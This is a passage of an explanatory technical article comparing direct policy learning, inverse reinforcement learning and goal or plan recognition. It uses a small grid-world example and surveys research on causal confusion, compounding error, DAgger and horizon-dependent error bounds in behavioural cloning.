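# Learning from observed behaviour: policy learning, inverse reinforcement learning and plan recognition compared

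## What can an observer learn from watching an agent act?

Learning from observed behaviour means using a record of what an agent did to work out what it will do next or why it acted as it did. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Roboticists study this because it is often easier to show a robot a task than to write the task down. Psychologists study it because people do it all the time, usually without noticing. The observer is the person or program that watches, and the demonstrator is the agent it watches, even if that agent does not intend to teach.

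Observers can want different things from the same record of behaviour. With a log of a driver's trips across a city, one observer might want to predict which way the driver will turn at a certain junction, while another might want to find out what the driver looks for in a route. A third might want to know where the driver is heading when a trip is only half finished.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use a driver like this to show how much the first two aims differ. A robot that copies the driver's turns has no example to follow at a junction the driver never visited, but one that has inferred that the driver likes high speed limits and few stop signs can plan new routes with the same qualities. Neither robot has yet inferred where the driver is going today.

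| What the observer wants to know | What it has to infer | Name of the task |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do in this state? | A policy: a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state | Direct policy learning |
| What does the agent want? | A reward function: a number for each state or action, standing for how much the agent wants it | Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) |
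| What is the agent trying to do now? | A goal, usually from a given set of candidates, or a whole plan | Goal recognition, plan recognition |

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It treats goal recognition as a problem that an observer faces while the agent is still acting, with only part of the behaviour to go on, and policy learning and IRL as ways of learning from demonstrations. Goal recognition can therefore use either one as a component. GRAIL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from past demonstrations, then labels new, unfinished behaviour with the goal whose policy fits it best.

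Of the methods in the table, only direct policy learning involves no claim about what the agent wants. The main issue in comparing the methods is what an observer gains and loses by leaving out such a claim.

### Separate origins and overlapping names

The methods come from largely separate research communities. Plan recognition is the oldest; *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* dates it to the late 1970s. It grew out of work on language understanding, where a program had to make sense of a character's actions in a story, and in the 1980s Henry Kautz turned it into a problem in logic. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of direct policy learning, came from robot driving. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN on examples of human driving to steer a van. Stuart Russell posed the problem of IRL in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for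 inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for it and suggested using it to acquire a skill from a demonstrator or to discover what reward a natural system is optimising.

Because of this history, researchers use terms inconsistently, "imitation learning" most of all. Gammelli and colleagues use it to cover both behavioural cloning and IRL, while Elhadad and colleagues use it for learning a policy and contrast it with IRL. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy but also list IRL as one of its branches, on the ground that copying is about "how" the expert acts and IRL is about "why". The confusion arises because many people run IRL only as a first step, then use the inferred reward to compute a policy. "Direct policy learning" is the safer term for learning a policy without first estimating a reward or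 a goal.

"Apprenticeship learning" also has more than one meaning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat it, along with "learning from demonstration", as a synonym for imitation learning. Gammelli and colleagues use it for a particular IRL algorithm from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). "Inverse optimal control" is another name for IRL.

"Inverse planning" comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a model of how people infer the mental states of others. The observer assumes that the agent plans more or less sensibly, then reasons backwards from its actions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) lists inverse planning separately from both IRL and plan recognition, but the distinction is slight. Inverse planning is best thought of as a style of inference that an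 observer can apply to goals or to rewards; the 2009 paper's keywords include both "goal inference" and "inverse reinforcement learning".

Freedman and Zilberstein (2019), in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, distinguish the three terms by what the observer is trying to work out. Activity recognition is about what the agent is doing at the moment, plan recognition is about what it is doing overall, and intent recognition is about why. In most work, this makes intent recognition the same as goal recognition. In a kitchen, the activity might be switching on a kettle, the goal might be breakfast, and the plan would be the whole sequence of steps, including those still to come. *Action Graphs for Performing Goal Recognition Design on Human-Inhabited Environments* notes that some earlier work uses "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably.

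### A small world to watch

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. For example, suppose an agent moves on a 3×3 grid, where the first coordinate counts cells eastward and the second counts them northward. It starts at S, at (0,0), and might go to A at (2,0) or B at (2,2).

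```
north
  2    .   .   B
  1    .   .   .
  0    S   .   A
       0   1   2   east
```

A state is the situation the agent is in, which on the grid is one of the nine cells. An action is something the agent can do in that state. On the grid, it can step north, south, east or west if there is a cell in that direction. The dynamics determine which state follows when the agent takes an action in a state. On the grid, a step east always leads one cell east, but in general the dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, because wheels can slip and other people can get in the way.

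Each step has a reward of −1, so the steps to A total −2 and the steps to B total −4. The set-up does not specify how much the agent values arriving at either place.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Trips on the grid are short, so we can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards directly. The horizon is the number of steps over which we judge behaviour. Four steps are enough to reach either place.

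A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and its return is the sum of its discounted rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state onward. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Suppose an agent at (0,1) is heading for B, and count only the reward of −1 for each step. Going north or east has a Q of −3 because B is three steps away. Going south has a Q of −5 because the agent takes one step to (0,0) and then needs four more to reach B. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q in each state, so from (0,1) it may go north or east but never south.

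An observer recorded ten trips from the start. On nine of them the agent went east, east and stopped at A. On the remaining trip it went north, north, east, east and stopped at B. Broken down by state, the record holds 22 actions:

| State | Action | Times |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | east | 9 |
| (0,0) | north | 1 |
| (1,0) | east | 9 |
| (0,1) | north | 1 |
| (0,2) | east | 1 |
| (1,2) | east | 1 |

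The agent never entered (1,1) or (2,1), so the record has no entry for either cell. Only one two-step route leads to A. Six four-step routes lead to B, and the agent took one of them. Another (east, east, north, north) passes through A.

This record includes the actions, but observers don't always have access to them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis separate "demonstrations", which contain states and actions, from "observations", which contain only the states the demonstrator passed through. The difference hardly matters on the grid, because two successive cells reveal the step between them, but it matters a lot for a video of someone's hands.

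### From wants to actions

A reward function alone does not imply any behaviour. Someone who badly wants to reach a destination may still take a wrong turn or plan only two steps ahead. To connect preferences to actions, an observer has to assume a decision rule, which maps a reward function to a policy and represents all of the agent's rationality and bias. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule the "behavioural model" and stress that the true link between human preferences and human behaviour is far too complicated for any simple rule to capture.

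The simplest decision rule is that the agent acts optimally. Its weakness is that a single mistake contradicts it. The usual repair is to assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but takes every action sometimes:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum over every action b available in s.

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. For the agent at (0,1) on its way to B, β = 0 gives each of the three available steps a probability of one third. At β = 1 the agent goes south about 6% of the time, and at β = 3 about 0.1%. As β grows without limit, the probability of going south approaches zero, and north and east approach one half each. Skalse and Abate call β a "temperature", which can mislead readers who know the term from physics, because a higher temperature there means more randomness, while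 a larger β means fewer errors. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value.

The same formula works for whole options instead of single steps. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it in this form:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(d)), with the sum over every option d in the choice set.

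An option can also be a complete route, and r(c) is then the reward of that route. This version is often more convenient, but the observer has to decide what the agent was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unstated choice set is risky because the observer may get it wrong. In the grid, the choice set affects the agent's predicted destination even when β is 0 and the agent has no preferences. If the agent picks between the two places, it ends up at B half the time, but if it picks among the seven shortest routes, it ends up at B six times in seven, because six of those routes lead there.

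Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula as the least committal assumption (formally, the distribution with the greatest entropy) about an agent whose choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. The larger the shortfall, the smaller the β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the formula is a case of Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on what other options are available. This property makes calculation easier, but it also causes the oddity with the seven routes, because each route keeps its own share however much it resembles the next one. The paper also notes that other models of noisy choice are plausible. Marketing researchers often use random-utility models, in which a person picks the best option after a random amount has been added to the value of each.

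### One form for three inferences

With a decision rule in hand, the tasks in the first table fit into a common form. The observer has some hypotheses, works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The last factor is the prior, the observer's belief before it saw anything. Freedman and Zilberstein describe recognition problems similarly, as a knowledge base, a sequence of observations and a list of hypotheses to match against those observations. Many working methods never do the full calculation. Jeon and colleagues note that it is often intractable for rewards, so researchers approximate it or settle for the single hypothesis that fits best. Early plan recognisers used no probabilities. The form is still useful for comparing the methods, because they differ in what counts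 as a hypothesis.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by two factors for each step: the probability that the agent picks the action it picked, and the probability that the dynamics then lead to the state that followed. In IRL, a hypothesis is a reward function. To get action probabilities from it, the observer must apply the decision rule, which requires the dynamics because the value of a step depends on where it leads.

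In goal recognition, the hypotheses are a short list of goals, such as "reach A" and "reach B", and the observed behaviour may be only the start of a trip. The method is otherwise much the same. For instance, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores how efficiently the observed actions spend resources on the way to each goal, then uses a Boltzmann distribution to turn the scores into P(actions | goal). In plan recognition, the hypotheses are whole plans instead of goals.

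In direct policy learning, the hypothesis is a policy, which already consists of action probabilities, so the observer needs no decision rule to produce them. The observer does not need the dynamics either, because their factors are the same under every policy and cancel when the observer compares policies. The comparison depends only on how often the agent took each action in each state. For the grid, those counts are the six rows of the record.

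## How can behaviour be copied without asking what it is for?

Behavioural cloning treats the record as a set of worked examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took. The observer fits a policy to these pairs with ordinary supervised learning, the kind of method that learns to label photographs. Gammelli and colleagues describe four steps, in which the observer collects the pairs, chooses a class of policies to search, chooses a loss (a measure of how badly a policy fits the pairs), and finds the policy in the class with the lowest loss. The clone then feeds its current state into that policy and takes the resulting action, or draws one at random if the policy gives probabilities.

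A common choice is the log loss. Apart from notation, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives it in this form:

L(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | s)), with the sum over every recorded pair of state s and action a.

A recorded action adds nothing to the log loss if the policy gave it probability 1, about 2.3 (using natural logarithms) for probability 0.1, and infinity for probability 0. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. By Bayes' rule, it is also the most probable policy given those actions, if the observer starts by treating all policies as equally probable.

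### Cloning the trips on the grid

The simplest class of policies for the grid is a table with separate probabilities for each cell. The log loss is lowest when these probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. From (0,0), the clone goes east with probability 0.9 and north with probability 0.1. In the other four cells where the agent acted, the clone always does what the agent did, although it has only one example for three of them. The total loss is 3.25, all from (0,0), the only cell where the agent's action varied. A table with even odds at (0,0) would have a loss of 6.93.

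If the observer counted wrong predictions instead, the best policy would always go east from the start. It would mispredict one action at (0,0), and the clone would never visit B.

With the log loss, the clone ends up at A on nine trips in ten and at B on the other one, as the agent did. But the record has no data for (1,1) or (2,1), so the loss is the same whatever probabilities the clone assigns in those cells.

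The observer can fill the gap by choosing a narrower class of policies. Suppose the policy may depend only on how far north the agent is. The best fit then goes east in the bottom row with probability 18/19, always north in the middle row, and always east in the top row. The loss rises to 3.92, but the clone now has an action for every cell, and at (1,1) it goes north. The agent might do the same, but the record contains no evidence either way. The clone goes north there because of the class the observer chose. Neural networks fill gaps for the same reason, though it is much harder to see which assumption is responsible.

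Pomerleau followed much the same steps with ALVINN. He collected the pairs by driving the vehicle himself, with coarse camera images as the states and steering angles as the actions, according to *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015). Bagnell calls ALVINN the seminal work in the field, but *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces cloning back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964.

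### What cloning takes for granted

Cloning assumes nothing about rewards, rationality or the dynamics. The demonstrator can be foolish, inconsistent or drunk, and the method works in the same way, mistakes included. But the observer does need four things:

- The observer must know which actions the demonstrator took.
- The demonstrator's policy must stay the same during the recording and afterwards. If the agent went to A nine times and then switched to B for good, the clone will still go to A on nine trips in ten.
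- The clone's inputs must include whatever the demonstrator acted on, and training must pick that out from everything else in them.
- The clone must act in states like those in the record. Otherwise small mistakes can compound, as each one leads to less familiar states.

The requirement about inputs is harder to meet than it looks, because a clone can fail when it receives too much information as well as too little.

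### A cue that accompanies the action

De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can fit the data very well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake for a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well. The first network's failure is called causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it.

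The same thing can happen on the grid if the clone's input also includes its previous step. The rule "repeat the last step" matches 11 of the 12 recorded steps that follow another step, missing only the turn at (0,2). A clone that followed the rule would push north against the edge of the grid there and never reach B.

To test for causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues took two standard control tasks and three Atari games and added the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this cue, and all of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Without the cue, performance approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong,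 the policy with the cue had the lower loss on held-out data but played worse.

They also point to driving results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Those researchers trained policies in a realistic video game, with and without the car's recent path as an input:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is a better fit) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
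| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. This evidence is weaker than that from the Atari tests, since the figures for interventions and collisions vary widely and nobody planted a known misleading cue. The history could have made the driving worse for some other reason.

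Held-out data cannot reveal the problem, because the misleading cue appears with the action there too. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom as low loss on recorded data but poor performance once the policy is in control.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network with randomly chosen inputs masked, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs. To find the right subset, they either ask the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree, or run the policies and compare the total reward of each run. Running the policies worked within tens of episodes on the two control tasks. It also helped in all three games, where asking the expert was ineffective. The more successful method therefore needs a reward signal, which cloning was supposed to do without. It also needs inputs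 that separate neatly into distinct factors, and they had tested it only in fairly simple settings.

Later methods use other knowledge instead of the reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action, so its method can train on recorded data alone. Pfrommer and colleagues find out which inputs to mask by varying the starting state of a run.

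None of this work has solved the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists a driving policy that learned that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that follow the camera angle and ignore their instructions. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and no special fix has been shown to work in another case. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about the cause, with some blaming the way a clone's actions change the states it meets rather than misleading cues. The two explanations are compatible, because a misleading cue does no harm until the clone's own behaviour breaks the link between the cue and the right action.

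### A reason the clone cannot see

The opposite problem arises when the demonstrator knows something that the record leaves out. Suppose someone tells the agent on the grid each morning where a parcel is waiting, and the agent always collects it. The parcel is at A on 90% of days and at B on the rest. The clone does not receive this message, so it goes to A on a random 90% of days and to B on the others, and it finds the parcel only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Always going to A would succeed 90% of the time. More recorded trips would not help, because the clone already has the frequencies right.

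Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that the damage can go further when a clone bases its next action on its own past actions. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not on the location θ, learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. This is a sound inference about the expert. But when the model itself picks a box at random, the same calculation makes it certain of a prize:

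P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1, with the sum over both locations.

The error is in P(θ | a), which treats the choice of box as evidence about the location. That was true of the expert, who knew the location, but it isn't true of the model. Ortega and colleagues correct the calculation by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the belief about the location unchanged:

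P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

They illustrate the consequences with a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, but the model is not told which one it is. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on a wrong one twice. In three more runs, a model that learned only from the payouts switched between machines at first but was mostly playing the best one by the end. The argument rests on the probability calculation, and three runs of each model are far too few to estimate how often the failure occurs.

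The correction requires a model of what the demonstrator might have known. Ortega and colleagues can train a clone to behave correctly if the expert is available to say what it would have done at each step, but they describe doing so from recordings alone as an open problem. The correction is hardly needed when the observations reveal the hidden information anyway. If the clone on the grid could see the parcel from the start, it would not need the message.

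### When the record contains only states

Videos of people doing things are plentiful, but the observer has to work out the actions before cloning them.

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, infer the demonstrator's actions with an inverse dynamics model, which gives the probability P(a | s, s′) that action a caused a change from state s to state s′. The learner first acts at random in its own environment and records what each action does. It fits the inverse model to this experience, uses the model to label each step of the demonstration with the most likely action, and then clones the labelled demonstration as usual. It can also try out the resulting policy, use the new experience to improve the inverse model, and repeat. Torabi and colleagues found that, in several simulated tasks, the method performed about as well as other imitation methods and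 learned faster once the demonstrations were available.

On the grid the labels are always right. If the agent sometimes slipped sideways, a move from (0,0) to (0,1) might be a step north or a failed step east, and the clone would copy any wrong guess. Repeating the procedure can make this worse. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) reports that the inverse model tends to deteriorate when retrained only on experience from the early, poor policies, so the method keeps some of the original random experience in the training data.

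*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) reverses the order. The learner first uses the states alone to infer a few distinct kinds of move that the demonstrator seems to make, and which kind it makes in each state. It then learns, through limited practice, which real action produces each kind. Either way, the learner needs some experience of how its own actions change the world. Ordinary cloning can do without knowledge of the dynamics only because the record includes the actions.

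### Robots trained by cloning

Cloning is now a standard way to train robot arms. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) call it the most common approach to learning control from camera images, but say that policies cloned for a single task remain brittle. They trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering many tasks, then fine-tuned them on individual new tasks. In their real-world trials, the evaluators did not know which policy was running. When setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the task's demonstrations did better than a policy trained from scratch on all of them.

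Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how the number of demonstrations affects four kinds of cloned policy. The task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds while ignoring two red balls, using an arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. An operator recorded the demonstrations by remote control. Every policy faced the same ten arrangements of the balls, and the study scored 1,340 attempts in all. The two best policies were ACT, which starts from scratch, and π0.5, which other developers had already trained on a large collection of robot data. Each figure is the number of successes in 40 attempts:

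| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

Pretraining helped a great deal when demonstrations were scarce. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations is less certain and could be due to chance. Cowling also used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so performance might have levelled off because of too little training. The study covers only one task and one arm. The operator who scored the attempts knew which policy was running, although a later check against the recordings changed only 27 scores.

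Another of the four, Diffusion Policy, left the arm where it was in 106 of 110 attempts. In the demonstrations, the operator typically paused for about 2.8 seconds before starting, and Cowling's simplest explanation is that the policy learned to stay still in the starting position. When trained on the same demonstrations with the pauses cut, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. An observer who knew that the goal was to move the ball would have discarded the pause, but a clone has no basis for treating it differently from the grasp. ACT and π0.5 were trained on the untrimmed demonstrations and started every time, so the type of policy and its training matter as well as the data.

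Larger datasets have not removed these difficulties. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released 3,553 hours of demonstrations of 195 tasks. Across their trained models, success on the real robot correlated significantly with training loss and with the error in predicted actions, but not with loss on held-out demonstrations. They had also recorded their box-folding demonstrations inside a cage and later corrections outside it. This difference was a misleading cue, and a policy that trained on the corrections alone got worse because it exploited the cue.

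### Language models as clones

Pretraining a language model is also behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. The dynamics are trivial, since each new token is appended to the text. Training minimises the same log loss as on the grid. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of example responses, so that it copies the kind of writer they want instead of writers in general.

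The actions are fully visible in this case, but the other requirements are less well met. Millions of writers do not share one stable policy, so the model has to infer from the text so far what sort of writer it is continuing. The writers also knew things they did not write down. Ortega and colleagues apply their argument to this problem. If a model treats its own earlier words as if a well-informed person had written them, it will take its guesses as evidence. They imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction, and then repeats the guess when the customer asks again. They expect the effect to be small when the text reveals what the writer knew, and large when the text is ambiguous.

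Their paper dates from 2021. Developers now usually follow these stages with reinforcement learning, which scores text the model itself has produced. This can correct errors that copying leaves, but someone has to supply the reward.

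## Why do copied policies go wrong, and when do they not?

A clone learns from states the demonstrator reached, but once it is in control it acts in states it reaches itself. Bagnell illustrates the problem with a racing game in which a program learns to steer from a person's laps. The program predicts the person's steering well, even on laps it did not train on. But eventually it steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge of the track. The person rarely went there, so the program has few examples to follow, and it steers worse and falls off. It falls off three or four times a lap, and recording more laps does not help.

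Researchers call this growth of small copying mistakes compounding error. On the grid, it could begin when the clone mistakenly steps north from (1,0) to (1,1), one of the two cells the agent never entered.

### How the loss grows with the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's at step t, in the states the demonstrator visits, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the H steps.

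Until its first mistake, the clone passes through the same states as the demonstrator, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, ε puts no limit on what the clone does, because it measures mistakes only in the demonstrator's states. In the worst case, the clone pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

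extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ ε_t = εH², with the sums over steps 1 to H.

If the clone got back on course immediately after each mistake, the extra cost would be only about εH. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the difference looks like this:

| Horizon H | Expected cost if each mistake costs one step | Expected cost if the clone never recovers | Bound εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
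| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

If a copied policy never recovers from a mistake, doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples its total error. At 100 steps, the bound on total error equals the maximum possible, so it provides no guarantee.

The quadratic growth can really happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it uses its own previous prediction instead.

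### Letting the learner ask

Pomerleau had already met this problem with ALVINN, and one of his remedies was to add synthetic examples to the training data. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects examples from the states the learner reaches:

1. The demonstrator acts as usual, and the learner clones the record.
2. The learner runs its policy. In each state it reaches, the demonstrator says what it would do there, but the learner carries on with its own action.
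3. The learner adds these states and answers to all the data it already has.
4. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

The first few policies may be so poor that they mostly reach irrelevant states, so the demonstrator can choose the actions for some of the steps in early rounds. At the end, the learner keeps the policy that did best in validation.

DAgger changes the growth of the loss because the learner now trains on its own states, so ε can measure its mistakes there. Imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps of a run and the demonstrator then takes over. Extending the learner's turn by one step makes a difference only if the two would choose different actions at that step, which happens with probability ε on average. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. Each extension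 then adds at most uε on average, and after H extensions the learner is acting throughout:

extra cost ≤ uεH.

The growth is therefore linear if the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with a loss that does not depend on the horizon, which is called the recoverability condition. On the grid, u is 2, because a wrong step wastes one move and the demonstrator needs another to undo it. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as the horizon, and the bound is again εH².

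DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of its policies satisfies this bound to within a constant. In this guarantee, ε is the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds. It may be higher than an ordinary clone's error, because the policy has to fit both the demonstrator's usual behaviour and the demonstrator's corrections. The proof also requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not provide, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without it.

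Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game, adding about one lap of data per round. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. They also tested it on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. Clones often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations had no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they learned how to escape once the training data included the planner's actions for those situations. The best DAgger policy averaged about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300.

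The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task the learner's earlier guesses affect only a small part of its next input, so mistakes are less likely to compound.

DAgger lets the observer ask the demonstrator questions, which isn't possible with an old log of a stranger's trips. Even a willing demonstrator has to judge situations it would never have got into. Cohen (2021) describes an imitator that asks for help only when it is uncertain, designed for environments that never reset after a mistake.

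The observer still makes no claim about what the demonstrator wants. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that interactive methods of this kind neither need nor benefit from information about the costs of actions. A mistake that causes a crash therefore counts the same as a harmless one. Their extension replaces the demonstrator's preferred action with an estimate of the cost of each action, so someone has to know the costs.

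### When a long horizon does no harm

Researchers long took quadratic growth to be the price of learning from recordings alone. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra show that this is too pessimistic. Their main result has four conditions:

- The class of policies Π that the observer searches contains the demonstrator's policy.
- The demonstrator is deterministic, so it never varies its action in a given state.
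- The total reward of a trajectory always lies between 0 and R.
- The observer has n independent trajectories and chooses the policy in Π with the lowest log loss.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected total reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Similar results hold for infinite classes.

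The horizon H can affect this formula only through R or |Π|. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the shortfall can grow linearly with H. If the policy also has separate parameters for every step, log |Π| grows with H, and the shortfall's growth is quadratic again. In practice, most policies use the same parameters at every step.

For example, an agent that always took the same step from each cell of the grid would have 5,184 possible policies. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the shortfall is below a tenth of R, the observer would need about 980 trips. That is a lot for such a small world, but the observer would need no more trips if each were a thousand steps long, provided R and the number of policies stayed the same.

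The earlier bound of εH² is still correct for a given ε. An error rate of 1% per step could mean one mistake in every 100-step trajectory, or 100 mistakes in one trajectory out of a hundred. The bound must cover the first case, which is much worse. Foster and colleagues instead use the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trajectory. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The shortfall is at most R times this probability. Minimising the log loss keeps the probability to roughly log |Π| / n, however long the trajectories are.

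Under the same conditions, no interactive method can improve on this for every class of policies. Asking the demonstrator what to do can still help in particular cases. For example, the demonstrator's first move may follow a complicated rule, but any mistake there may be easy to correct on the second move. A clone has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can do well by learning only the correction.

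The first condition, that the class contains the true policy, is the most doubtful, and Bagnell considers it far too strict. If the class doesn't contain the true policy, the shortfall can include a term as large as RH times the error rate of the best policy in the class, so it can again depend on the horizon. The racing game probably fails this condition, because the program's steering was a linear function of a small image and a human driver's is not. The program also steered by a continuous amount and was trained on squared error, so its falls do not contradict the new result.

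Foster and colleagues made sure the condition held in their experiments by giving each clone the same network architecture as its expert. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complicated policy.

People also rarely act deterministically. With a stochastic demonstrator, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. If every step carries a reward, the number of trajectories the observer needs can again grow with H² in the worst case, even if it can ask questions. The agent on the grid is stochastic, since it sometimes goes north from the start. The writers whose text a language model copies are stochastic too, though the model does use the same parameters for every token.

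### When small errors never vanish

Some actions, such as a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint, can take any value in a range. A clone will almost never match such an action exactly, so it disagrees with the demonstrator in nearly every trajectory, and counting those trajectories is no longer useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead examines whether small deviations die out or grow.

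A copied policy's deviations can provably grow exponentially even when the system is strongly stable, meaning that any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. The proof covers a setting in which the dynamics and the demonstrator are smooth and deterministic, and the learner has only recordings and does not know the dynamics.

Even so, there are families of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to about ε_n with n trajectories, but will do much worse once it acts. For any learner that returns a policy of a certain simple kind, at least one problem in the family has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

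min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

L limits how steeply the policy can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. The second term caps the growth, but before the cap applies, the factor 1.05^H rises from about 132 at 100 steps to about 17,000 at 200.

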